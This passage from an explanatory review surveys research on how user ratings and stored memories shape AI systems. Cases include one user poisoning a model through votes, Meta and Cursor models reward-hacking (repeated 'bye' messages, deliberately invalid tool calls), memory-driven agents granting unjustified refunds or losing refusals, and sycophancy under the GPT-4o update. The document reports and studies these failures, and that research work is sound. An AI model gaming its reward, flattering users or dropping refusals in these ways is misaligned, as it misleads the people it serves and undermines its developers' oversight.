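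So a flattering chatbot may not have learned to flatter from its users. This does not conflict with what Williams and colleagues found, because they compared the same model before and after training on ratings.

### One user's votes

Hillel and colleagues at MIT tested how much a single user could change a model if they could only send prompts and vote on its replies. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on a mix of these votes and ordinary feedback from a public dataset.

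About 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. Before training, the model chose a false claim about an imaginary animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests. Afterwards it chose the claim in 65%, or 51% with a weaker version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

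In the financial news tests, 100 malicious examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. When the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples, so that only about 1% of the feedback was malicious, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The number of malicious examples mattered much more than their share of the feedback. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker's votes all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary votes concern other matters and do little to counteract them.

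The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At the same scale, it mostly gave its original answers about the animal and the financial news. In a larger test, where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, only 16% of open-ended answers contained the false claim. Code was an exception, as 200 malicious examples were enough for 60% of the model's solutions to contain the security flaw that the attacker had rewarded. With another common training method, the false claim about the animal appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones.

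Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does occasionally than to make it contradict what it learned in training. If so, flattery should be easier to reinforce than a false fact. The study concerned deliberate sabotage, and casual users are unlikely to vote for the same false claim 200 times. But they could reward the same kind of flattery without planning to, and their votes would then also push the model in one direction. The researchers could not test the safeguards in commercial products and contacted the major AI companies about the weakness.

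### Training on real users' reactions

Companies have run tests with real users that the academic researchers could not. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's AI assistant on heart reactions, which users can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart. They trained a separate model to predict which replies would get one, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

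The experiment compared three versions of the model, which differed in training only in the weight given to hearts. Each version was tested on at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
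| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful, and their safety scores fell by similar amounts. The prediction model sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, because users seldom put a heart on them. Filtering its training data hardly helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counter this.

The "bye" column shows signs of reward hacking, raising the reward signal in a way the designers did not want. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even when the user had not finished. Han and colleagues did not see this repetition in the moderate version, but it also said "bye" more often than the baseline and asked only about half as many follow-up questions.

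The moderate version is some of the best evidence that training on real reactions can please users without obvious damage. However, its gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 19%. The assistant also scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may be especially open to flattery. The published results do not show whether either version treated vulnerable users differently, which is the harm Williams and colleagues found.

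Meta used user reactions more cautiously in its role-playing characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting, but used these predictions only to select example replies for training. The researchers found users' signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and consider it an open question how to use them directly as a reward.

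In seven-day tests after the public launch, seven of eight new versions increased how often people used the characters, by up to 8.8%, and how much they did with them, by up to 19.4%. The characters' violations of their creators' instructions also fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions.

Version 12 was the exception. A reward model based on users' conversations scored it higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, while one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 also used far more emojis. With real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and now treats a rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two models' rates, as a warning. This check can catch replies that only appear engaging, but it would miss a reply that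 keeps someone chatting all week and harms them later.

Cursor has also found reward hacking in Composer, its coding model. At first, Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool request, such as a faulty command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, because those examples never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by including these examples in training and treating them as bad. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user to clarify the task.

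According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits after this kind of training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The improvements are small, but they come from real work rather than simulated users.

Cursor describes each attempt at reward hacking as effectively "a bug report" that helps it improve the training. This is more hopeful than Carroll's comparison to whack-a-mole, perhaps partly because the tasks differ. A broken tool request leaves a record that engineers can find and count. But when a chatbot talks someone out of a booking to hide an error, the conversation may look like ordinary advice, and the user may give it a thumbs-up.

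## Experiments on memory and learning after release

Even if a company never trains on its users' ratings, its system may still adapt to them through its memory. Researchers have tested this with chatbots that keep profiles of their users and with agents that keep records of their own work.

### From a conversation to a stored note

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how commercial memory systems work. A language model extracts short notes from a conversation, and the system stores them as plain text or in a more structured form, such as a graph of linked facts. When the user comes back, the system retrieves notes and places them in the prompt with the new question. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), prompts that people have extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that these assistants usually add a fixed set of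 memories at the start of every conversation instead of selecting notes for each question.

An agent's notes can also record what it did and how that turned out. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the process as a formula, which in words is:

action = model with fixed weights, applied to (new task + notes retrieved for that task)

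Only the notes change as the agent gains experience. Suppose a note records that a customer complained about a late parcel, the agent offered a refund and the customer gave five stars. When the next complaint arrives, the model reads this note along with the complaint. Language models tend to follow patterns in their prompts, so the agent becomes more likely to offer a refund again.

One note can therefore matter more than one rating does in training. Training combines each rating with many others, but if an agent has a single note about complaints, that note is all the experience it can draw on. Similarly, in the simulation by Goumas and colleagues, one encounter could largely determine how fast-learning animals treated the next person.

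### Agents that repeat what earned a high rating

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. The agent stored its past interactions with their ratings and looked up relevant ones when a new customer wrote. Every 10 rounds, the researchers tested it with 10 queries of the same kind. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Shao and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that offers refunds to customers who have not asked for them.

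The simulation used one model, and the explanation rests on the researchers' reading of the logs. Rerunning the simulation without that one rating would test the cause more firmly. Even so, the change came suddenly after 50 uneventful rounds, so anyone monitoring such an agent would have had no warning.

For a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request for which the highly rated action was wrong. In one case, a user had been shot, and the medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the past ratings against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of the models gave an unsafe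 answer. Of the seven models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 the least.

The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the 60% figure measures how models respond to misleading histories, not how often real customers would produce them.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 11 newer models. They also tried adding safety instructions to the prompt. The table averages their results across the models.

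| Field | Unsafe replies without memory | With memory | With memory and safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Customer service gives the clearest evidence, because the models almost never went wrong there until they had the ratings to follow. The sales cases are weaker, since most models often gave unsafe replies even without memory. This result also conflicts with the earlier finding that no model gave unsafe replies without memory. The two studies tested different models, and Liu and colleagues used only a language model to judge the replies, whereas Shao and colleagues also used a human judge.

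Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe replies in any field, with or without memory. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe replies to every sales and service case once it had memory, but to none of the finance cases. Following past ratings is therefore common among these models but not inevitable. The tests do not show what Claude Sonnet 4.5 did differently.

The safety instructions worked unevenly. They cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe replies from 100% to 0% in sales but left it at 100% in customer service, and they made two other models do worse in sales. Shao and colleagues had more success when they told models to treat memories as references and decide for themselves, which lowered the average rate of unsafe replies from 71.8% to 51.4%.

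### Agents that refuse less after ordinary work

Shao and colleagues also found a large loss of safety that did not involve user ratings. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through a set of software problems three times and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then placed these summaries in its prompt and asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% before this experience to 54.4% afterwards, while the rate at which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases after the experience, it neither refused nor succeeded.

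Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references raised refusals to 66.9%, still well below their original level. Shao and colleagues suggest that the coding agent and the refund agent both rely uncritically on past experience. But the refund agent was following ratings, while the coding agent had only accumulated strategies for getting work done, so a company could remove every rating from an agent's memory and still have the coding agent's problem.

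Agents that trained their own weights on tasks they had made up also became less safe. Their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, whereas the refund agent changed suddenly.

Zhao and colleagues studied why ordinary work makes agents less careful. They gave seven models notes taken only from harmless web tasks or household chores, then tested them on harmful ones. All seven carried out more of the harmful tasks in all three sets of tests. On one set of web tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the agents kept adding notes as they worked, most of the decline in safety came early, and no model returned to its original level.

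A longer prompt can itself make a model less reliable, so the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web tasks, almost the same as before it had any notes. It carried out 51% when it had notes that it was still updating, so the content of the notes was responsible for the increase. Retrieving more notes at a time also made unsafe behaviour more common, even though each note was harmless.

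The researchers read cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the notes described steps for completing a task, such as opening something and putting an object inside. A step like lighting a fire can be reasonable in one household task and dangerous in another. A collection of completed tasks contains far more examples of how to proceed than of when to stop.

An agent in real use would also meet harmful requests, and its notes on those could teach it to refuse. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding experience from 50 harmful tasks to the agents' memories. GPT-4o became steadily less safe on web tasks when the notes showed agents carrying out the harmful tasks. Notes that included refusals, alone or mixed with completed tasks, prevented most of the rise in unsafe acts. But GPT-4o then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks, which suggests that it had begun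 to refuse some of them.

### Personal profiles and agreement

A note about a user's beliefs or self-image may be enough to make a chatbot agree with the user. The main studies of this effect test whether personal information changes a model's answers, but they don't include user rewards.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues built a chatbot, and 38 students at US colleges sent it their everyday questions for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without these conversations as context, and had a language model judge whether each reply acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking.

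Most models became more agreeable when given context from a user's conversations, but the effect depended on the form of that context. A memory profile, which summarised what the conversations revealed about the user, increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations themselves increased agreement by 25%, while the profile made no significant difference. Neither had a significant effect on GPT-5.1.

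The researchers also had two of the models explain political topics, and asked participants how well the explanations reflected their own views. The match improved only when a model could infer those views. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. Poor memory can therefore accidentally protect a user from a chatbot that echoes their politics.

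A user may be right, so more agreement is not always worse. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only agreement that the facts or the situation did not justify. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented people and labelled the claims in advance, for instance as false or disputed. They then put different text before each message and compared the replies of 14 models.

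| Text placed before the message | Change in unjustified agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the person | +7.0 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.5 |
| Profile, then long maths, science and coding text | +2.4 |
| Long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Long maths, science and coding text alone | −1.5 |

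A profile of someone else made little difference. All 14 models agreed more when they had the person's own profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The people and their profiles were artificial, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test rather than an estimate of what happens in real products.

In the same study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded replies in three public datasets of human preferences to see whether the preference data that companies use to train models favours agreement. The preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three datasets. Much of the preference for agreement concerned claims that deserved it, such as correct factual statements. The researchers conclude that this weakens the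 simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

However, their results for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two replies, are less reassuring. When users made mistaken claims about morality or their dealings with other people, the more agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries, it had a slight disadvantage. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to casual user feedback, because voters judge replies in their own conversations.

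These margins are not directly comparable with the effect of profiles, because they describe which replies people chose, and the researchers did not train models on those choices. They did train one small model using language models as judges. After training, unjustified agreement was 39.9% when the judges' instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness, compared with 36.9% when they favoured the opposite values. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, so this result shows a possible cause rather than a typical effect.

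### What gets lost in the notes

Bensal and colleagues tested whether models are more sycophantic when given notes from a conversation than when given the whole conversation. Their benchmark, MIST, uses 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas on which people largely agree. For each, they generated a short conversation in which a user expressed a mistaken view and an assistant responded. They then asked a model the question with no history, with the full conversation, or with notes made from it by one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep).

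They defined sycophancy strictly:

sycophancy rate = questions on which the model switched to the user's wrong answer ÷ questions it answered correctly with no history

The results for GPT-5.2 were as follows. The small rates with no history reflect variation between repeated runs.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
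| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Mem0's notes on the moral conversations averaged only 47 tokens, yet they misled the model far more than the full conversations did, probably because Mem0 kept the user's opinion and dropped the assistant's objections. When Bensal and colleagues made the assistant criticise the user's view instead of supporting it, sycophancy on moral dilemmas fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. Zep seems to record more of what the assistant said.

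If the user admitted the mistake after this criticism, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. When the user had been right from the start, the model with Mem0's notes corrected 87% of the moral answers it had first got wrong. The model appears to follow the user's recorded opinion, right or wrong, so the notes help well-informed users but mislead others.

The researchers tried three fixes on Mem0. The first added a warning to the prompt that memories might contain opinions or misconceptions. The second extracted notes from the assistant's messages as well as the user's. The third replaced the notes with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation, compressed about as much as the notes so that extra detail would not explain any improvement. They also tested how well each version recalled facts from long conversations.

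| Version | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas | Accuracy at recalling facts |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's messages | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| With summaries | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best and did not impair recall, which suggests that a system can remember its users without becoming this sycophantic. The model was still more sycophantic with summaries than with the full conversation. Bensal and colleagues also caution that their summaries cannot reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as a user's history grew. The fix that added the assistant's messages labelled every message as the user's, so the notes often attributed both the mistake and its correction to the same person. The researchers tested the fixes only on Mem0, so it is unknown whether any would help other memory systems.

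### Why the figures differ so much

PersistBench, a benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, reports by far the highest rates of sycophancy. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97.8% on its 200 sycophancy tests. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 59%. Taken alone, these figures could overstate how sycophantic memory makes chatbots.

The way the researchers built and scored the tests explains much of the result. They used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made three models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. People checked that the cases were realistic, but the search still favoured difficult ones. Each model answered every question three times and failed the question if any reply was sycophantic, so a model that gave one sycophantic reply to each question would have a 100% failure rate. The benchmark is therefore better evidence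 of how models can fail than of how often they do. Memory did contribute, since failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories.

The studies also differ on which kind of context does the most harm. In MIST, short notes did more harm than the full conversation, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from a short profile than from a long conversation. Jain and colleagues found the opposite with Llama 4 Scout. That model also became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations unrelated to the user, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that long impersonal text slightly reduced unjustified agreement. Their text consisted of technical questions and answers, which may encourage a more critical tone than ordinary chat.

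The 7-point increase is the most useful estimate of the average effect, because it covers many models and excludes warranted agreement. The MIST results on moral dilemmas show that a particular memory system can do much worse. Neither measures the rate among ordinary users, whose stored memories may be sparse, out of date or irrelevant to what they ask next.

PersistBench can also be used to test fixes, because it includes 100 questions on which memory should help. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving the model only memories that closely resembled the user's question. As they made the filter stricter, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Using another model to choose relevant memories preserved more of the benefit but hardly reduced sycophancy, since a user's mistaken belief about a subject is often relevant to a question about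 it.

An automated search for good instructions produced a better compromise, a prompt that told the model to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts. Like the summaries in MIST, this prompt kept the information but changed how the model used it. Deleting memories is a separate remedy that more closely parallels how people manage wildlife.

### The case for continual learning

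Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that systems trained by reinforcement learning should keep learning after release. Developers usually train such a system, release it and leave it unchanged until its performance drops far enough for them to retrain it. Behdin and colleagues think this wastes feedback that the system is already receiving.

They argue that the world is too complex for a system to learn everything useful about it during training, and that it keeps changing. Some changes come from outside, such as new software or seasonal demand, and others come from the system's own actions. Its owners may also change what they want, and situations will arise that nobody foresaw. A fixed system gets worse at its job under these conditions. If a system keeps receiving a reliable measure of its performance, it can do better by learning from it than by staying fixed, so the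 best system would never stop learning.

They accept that some systems can stop learning, such as a checkers program that already plays perfectly. They also exclude cases where no trustworthy feedback is available after release.

Besides Cursor's frequently updated model for suggesting code, another example is a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced in 2021. It learned from completed matches how to assign drivers to passengers. Each assignment moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next, a process that is hard to simulate fully in advance. Lyft first tested the system by alternating between it and the existing method. The new system let drivers complete millions more rides a year, raised annual revenue by more than $30 million and shortened pickup times. Its developers still acknowledged that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

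One objection to learning after release is that the system may turn into something nobody tested, whereas a developer can test a fixed system thoroughly beforehand. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed system is not safe either, because the world changes around it and people must eventually intervene. They recommend monitoring performance and safety continually and keeping an older version ready in case the new one misbehaves. Their argument is especially strong for sycophancy, because a model that keeps learning could adjust when users object to flattery.

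Experiments with language models also show large gains. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested an agent that handled requests from simulated bank customers. It could search about 700 policy documents and had to make the right changes to a database. The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times. After each attempt, it learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a short rule for next time. In a second version, it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

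Mistral Large, an open model, succeeded 1.6 times as often with memory as without it when the agent got only the verdicts, and 2.6 times as often when it also got corrections. It solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. Corrections also raised the success rate of the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model improved when it used notes the other had written, so one agent's experience can benefit others.

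The four attempts used the same tasks, so an agent could succeed by applying a rule it had written about the same request. This is useful to a bank with recurring problems, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would handle new problems better. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, updated the weights of Qwen3-8B during use. The model had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacking model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. The system saved each conversation with a score for whether Qwen3-8B had kept to the rules, trained it on these conversations in the background and loaded the updated weights while the model was still in use.

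The original model resisted 27.2% of attacks. After learning from 100 scenarios, the best version resisted 75.2%, though that figure includes scenarios it had trained on. On scenarios it had not yet reached, it averaged 61.2%. Showing the model past examples without changing its weights did not help, as it then resisted 24.1%. In this experiment, learning after release made a model safer, whereas the coding agent lost its refusals.

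### Whether the gains had side effects

The banking study measured how often and how consistently the agent succeeded, and whether it retained what it had learned. The CLaaS study measured whether the model forgot how to handle earlier attacks, and found that its resistance to them fell by an average of 4.2 percentage points after further training. These checks are important, but they cover only the task each system was learning. They would not show whether the banking agent had become more willing to carry out harmful requests, or whether the rule-following model had started refusing reasonable ones. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that both are worth testing, because their agents became less safe after learning only from harmless tasks and less useful after learning to refuse.

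The quality of the feedback is a larger concern. Tablan and colleagues' agent received a verdict based on whether the database was correct, and CLaaS automatically checked whether the model had followed its rules. Neither system could improve its score just by pleasing someone. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to feedback that developers can trust, but they count clicks and accepted suggestions as reliable. A click or thumbs-up may not reflect what users want as closely as a completed ride reflects what Lyft and its passengers want.

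Tablan and colleagues say that one real-world equivalent of their verdict is a customer confirming that a problem has been solved. The refund agent received a signal much like this. Both agents stored lessons about what had worked, and a happy customer could make an unjustified refund look like success. The banking agent could save a lesson only after a task was over and the verdict had arrived. This helped guard against the agent's own mistakes, but it would not have helped if the verdict had been wrong.

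Behdin and colleagues also mention a recommendation system whose suggestions change what its users like. They see this as a reason for the system to keep learning, because the old model no longer fits its users. But a system that keeps adapting to preferences it helped create could also make its users easier to please, which is the problem Krueger and colleagues investigated.

Liu and colleagues looked for side effects of training on users' satisfaction. They had models talk to simulated users, some of them biased, and trained four open models on the conversations that the users had rated highly. They then tested separately whether the trained models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Training on biased users' preferences made the models more dishonest than training on ordinary users' preferences did. The difference was smaller with KTO, the method Williams and colleagues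 mainly used, than with training the models to imitate the chosen conversations. A stronger test of continual learning would train the same agent once on verified outcomes and once on customers' ratings, then check both versions for dishonesty and for compliance with requests the agent used to refuse, as well as for completed tasks.

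## What users reward, and what happened when products trained on it

Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate their gameable users, so their experiments could not show how many real people would reward a harmful or dishonest reply. Other researchers have tested how people respond to flattering advice, and OpenAI and Cursor have described what happened when they trained products on user reactions.

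### Advice that takes the user's side

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel usually tells only one side of it, and there is no established correct answer to check the reply against. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models approve of what the user has done. They call excessive approval of this kind social sycophancy. A model can be sycophantic in this way even when it disagrees with the user, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

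The team gave three collections of prompts to 11 models, including GPT‑4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Another language model judged whether each reply approved of the user's action. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, people had approved 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The second collection was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and members vote on who was wrong. Voters had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto work, the models approved 47% of the time.

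Cheng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points, which would make it a gap between rates and not a ratio. The average also combines measures that aren't comparable. The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% only because the team chose posts on which the vote went against the writer, and the 47% for harmful acts is the models' own rate, with no human rate subtracted. The rates for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear side. These were most of the median model's replies, since it took a side in only 885 replies about advice and 1,432 about harmful acts.

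Three experiments with 2,405 people in the US then tested how such approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas in which Reddit voters had condemned the writer but GPT‑4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the voters. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. The flattering chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial products do.

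| Effect of flattering replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined dilemma, varying the tone | Imagined dilemma, varying the stated author | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The 10% fall is about half a point on the participants' seven-point scale. An exploratory analysis of their letters to the other person found a clearer difference. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

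Participants nevertheless preferred the flattery. They rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. How much a reply swayed them did not clearly depend on whether its tone was warm or mechanical, or on whether they were told a person or an AI had written it, although they rated replies higher when they thought a person had written them. Participants often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many probably did not recognise the flattery.

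These results suggest that gameable users may be much more than a small minority on questions about personal conflicts. Cheng and colleagues found that the preference for flattery did not depend clearly on age, personality or experience with AI. The share of gameable users matters because, in the worked example earlier, a model that could not tell users apart learned to flatter everyone only if more than one user in seven was gameable. But the average preference could hide large differences between participants, some of whom may have preferred the critical reply.

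The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves rather than criticism making them less sure. The experiments also measured what participants intended to do after a single exchange, not whether they went on to apologise. According to Fortune (2026), none of the AI companies directly commented on the study.

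### Who clicks, and on what

Unlike participants in an experiment, users of a product don't have to rate replies, and the few who do may not be typical. The largest published set of real ratings is in *Who's in Charge?*, which covers 563,612 rated interactions with Claude between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8% of them.

The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that other people were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Severe cases were rare in ordinary use, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer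 than one in 1,000 conversations.

This is evidence that real users reward some of the behaviour that worries researchers, but it is weaker than experimental evidence. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, and each rating applied to a whole conversation.

The share of positive ratings rose from about 76% in October 2024 to about 84% a year later, while signs of these risks became more common. Better models may explain the rise in approval, and the two trends may be unrelated. But a company that tracked only approval would have missed the increase in signs of risk.

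Companies often train on a reward model's predictions instead of the ratings. The same researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out risky replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model pick the best. The replies it picked were risky about as often as the replies overall. The reward model was therefore less biased than the users' ratings would suggest, but training on it would not have reduced the problem much.

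Users of other products mostly give feedback when they are unhappy. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) reports that people who rated a search engine's answers gave about 17 negative ratings for each positive one. *WildReward* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,000 follow-up messages from people's conversations with chatbots. About 17% contained negative feedback, such as pointing out an error, 1% contained positive feedback, and the rest contained neither.

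The balance between complaints and praise matters because they teach a model different things. A complaint about a wrong answer pushes a model towards accuracy, while a thumbs-up for a comforting answer may not. But complaints can also mislead. *WildReward* found users objecting when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request, and a system trained on those objections would learn to refuse less often.

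Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT launched. They recruited mainly people who had given feedback, and more than three-quarters of respondents were under 35. About 76% had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and just over half of those said they did so about half the time or more when they used ChatGPT. By contrast, developers rated 0.6% of turns in the Google logs that Nam and colleagues studied. The figures conflict less than they appear to, because one click in a long session would count as rating that session, and people may overestimate how often they click.

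Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have given a thumbs rating. Among the listed motives for writing comments, contributing to AI development was the most common and raising a social or ethical concern was the least common. If that holds more widely, ratings reflect whether an answer worked more than whether it was good for the person who asked. But the sample isn't representative of any particular population, and ChatGPT now has a far larger and more varied set of users.

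### What companies may do with ratings and chats

A thumbs-up can act as a reward only if the company trains on it. Companies set out in their policies how they may use feedback, with different rules for individuals and businesses.

| Product | Training on chats | Training on rated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex for individuals | Allowed unless the user opts out | Allowed even if the user has opted out |
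| ChatGPT for businesses and OpenAI's API | Not by default | Allowed if the customer chooses to share feedback |
| Claude for individuals | Allowed if the user's settings permit it | Allowed |
| Claude for commercial customers | Allowed if the customer agrees | Allowed |

OpenAI applies an opt-out only to new conversations. Business customers can use settings to share feedback, test data or whole inputs and outputs, which OpenAI may use to measure quality and train later models.

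Anthropic keeps individual users' chats for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they don't. It does not use deleted conversations for future training, but deleting a conversation does not undo training already done. It also excludes incognito chats, even for users who have agreed to training. For commercial customers, however, Anthropic says that it may be able to train on a conversation if one of their employees clicks a thumbs button.

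These policies allow companies to train on a conversation, but they don't show whether it ever affects a model, or whether it is used as a reward, an example to imitate or part of a test. They can also make the available data less representative. If a ChatGPT user opts out of training but rates a few replies, OpenAI can train only on those few conversations, which are probably the ones the user felt most strongly about.

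Companies' research gives a better idea of how they use or might use the data. Meta has trained test versions of its assistant on heart reactions. Nam and colleagues at Google proposed selecting training examples for coding assistants by detecting users' satisfaction and frustration, because searching the logs by hand would take too long.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

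OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It was already using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models. In a fuller account published on May 2, OpenAI said the update added another reward signal based on those ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

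OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not publish the weights of the signals, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply beats a flattering one by 1 point on the primary signal, but loses to it by 2 points on ratings:

advantage of honesty = weight of primary signal × 1 − weight of ratings × 2

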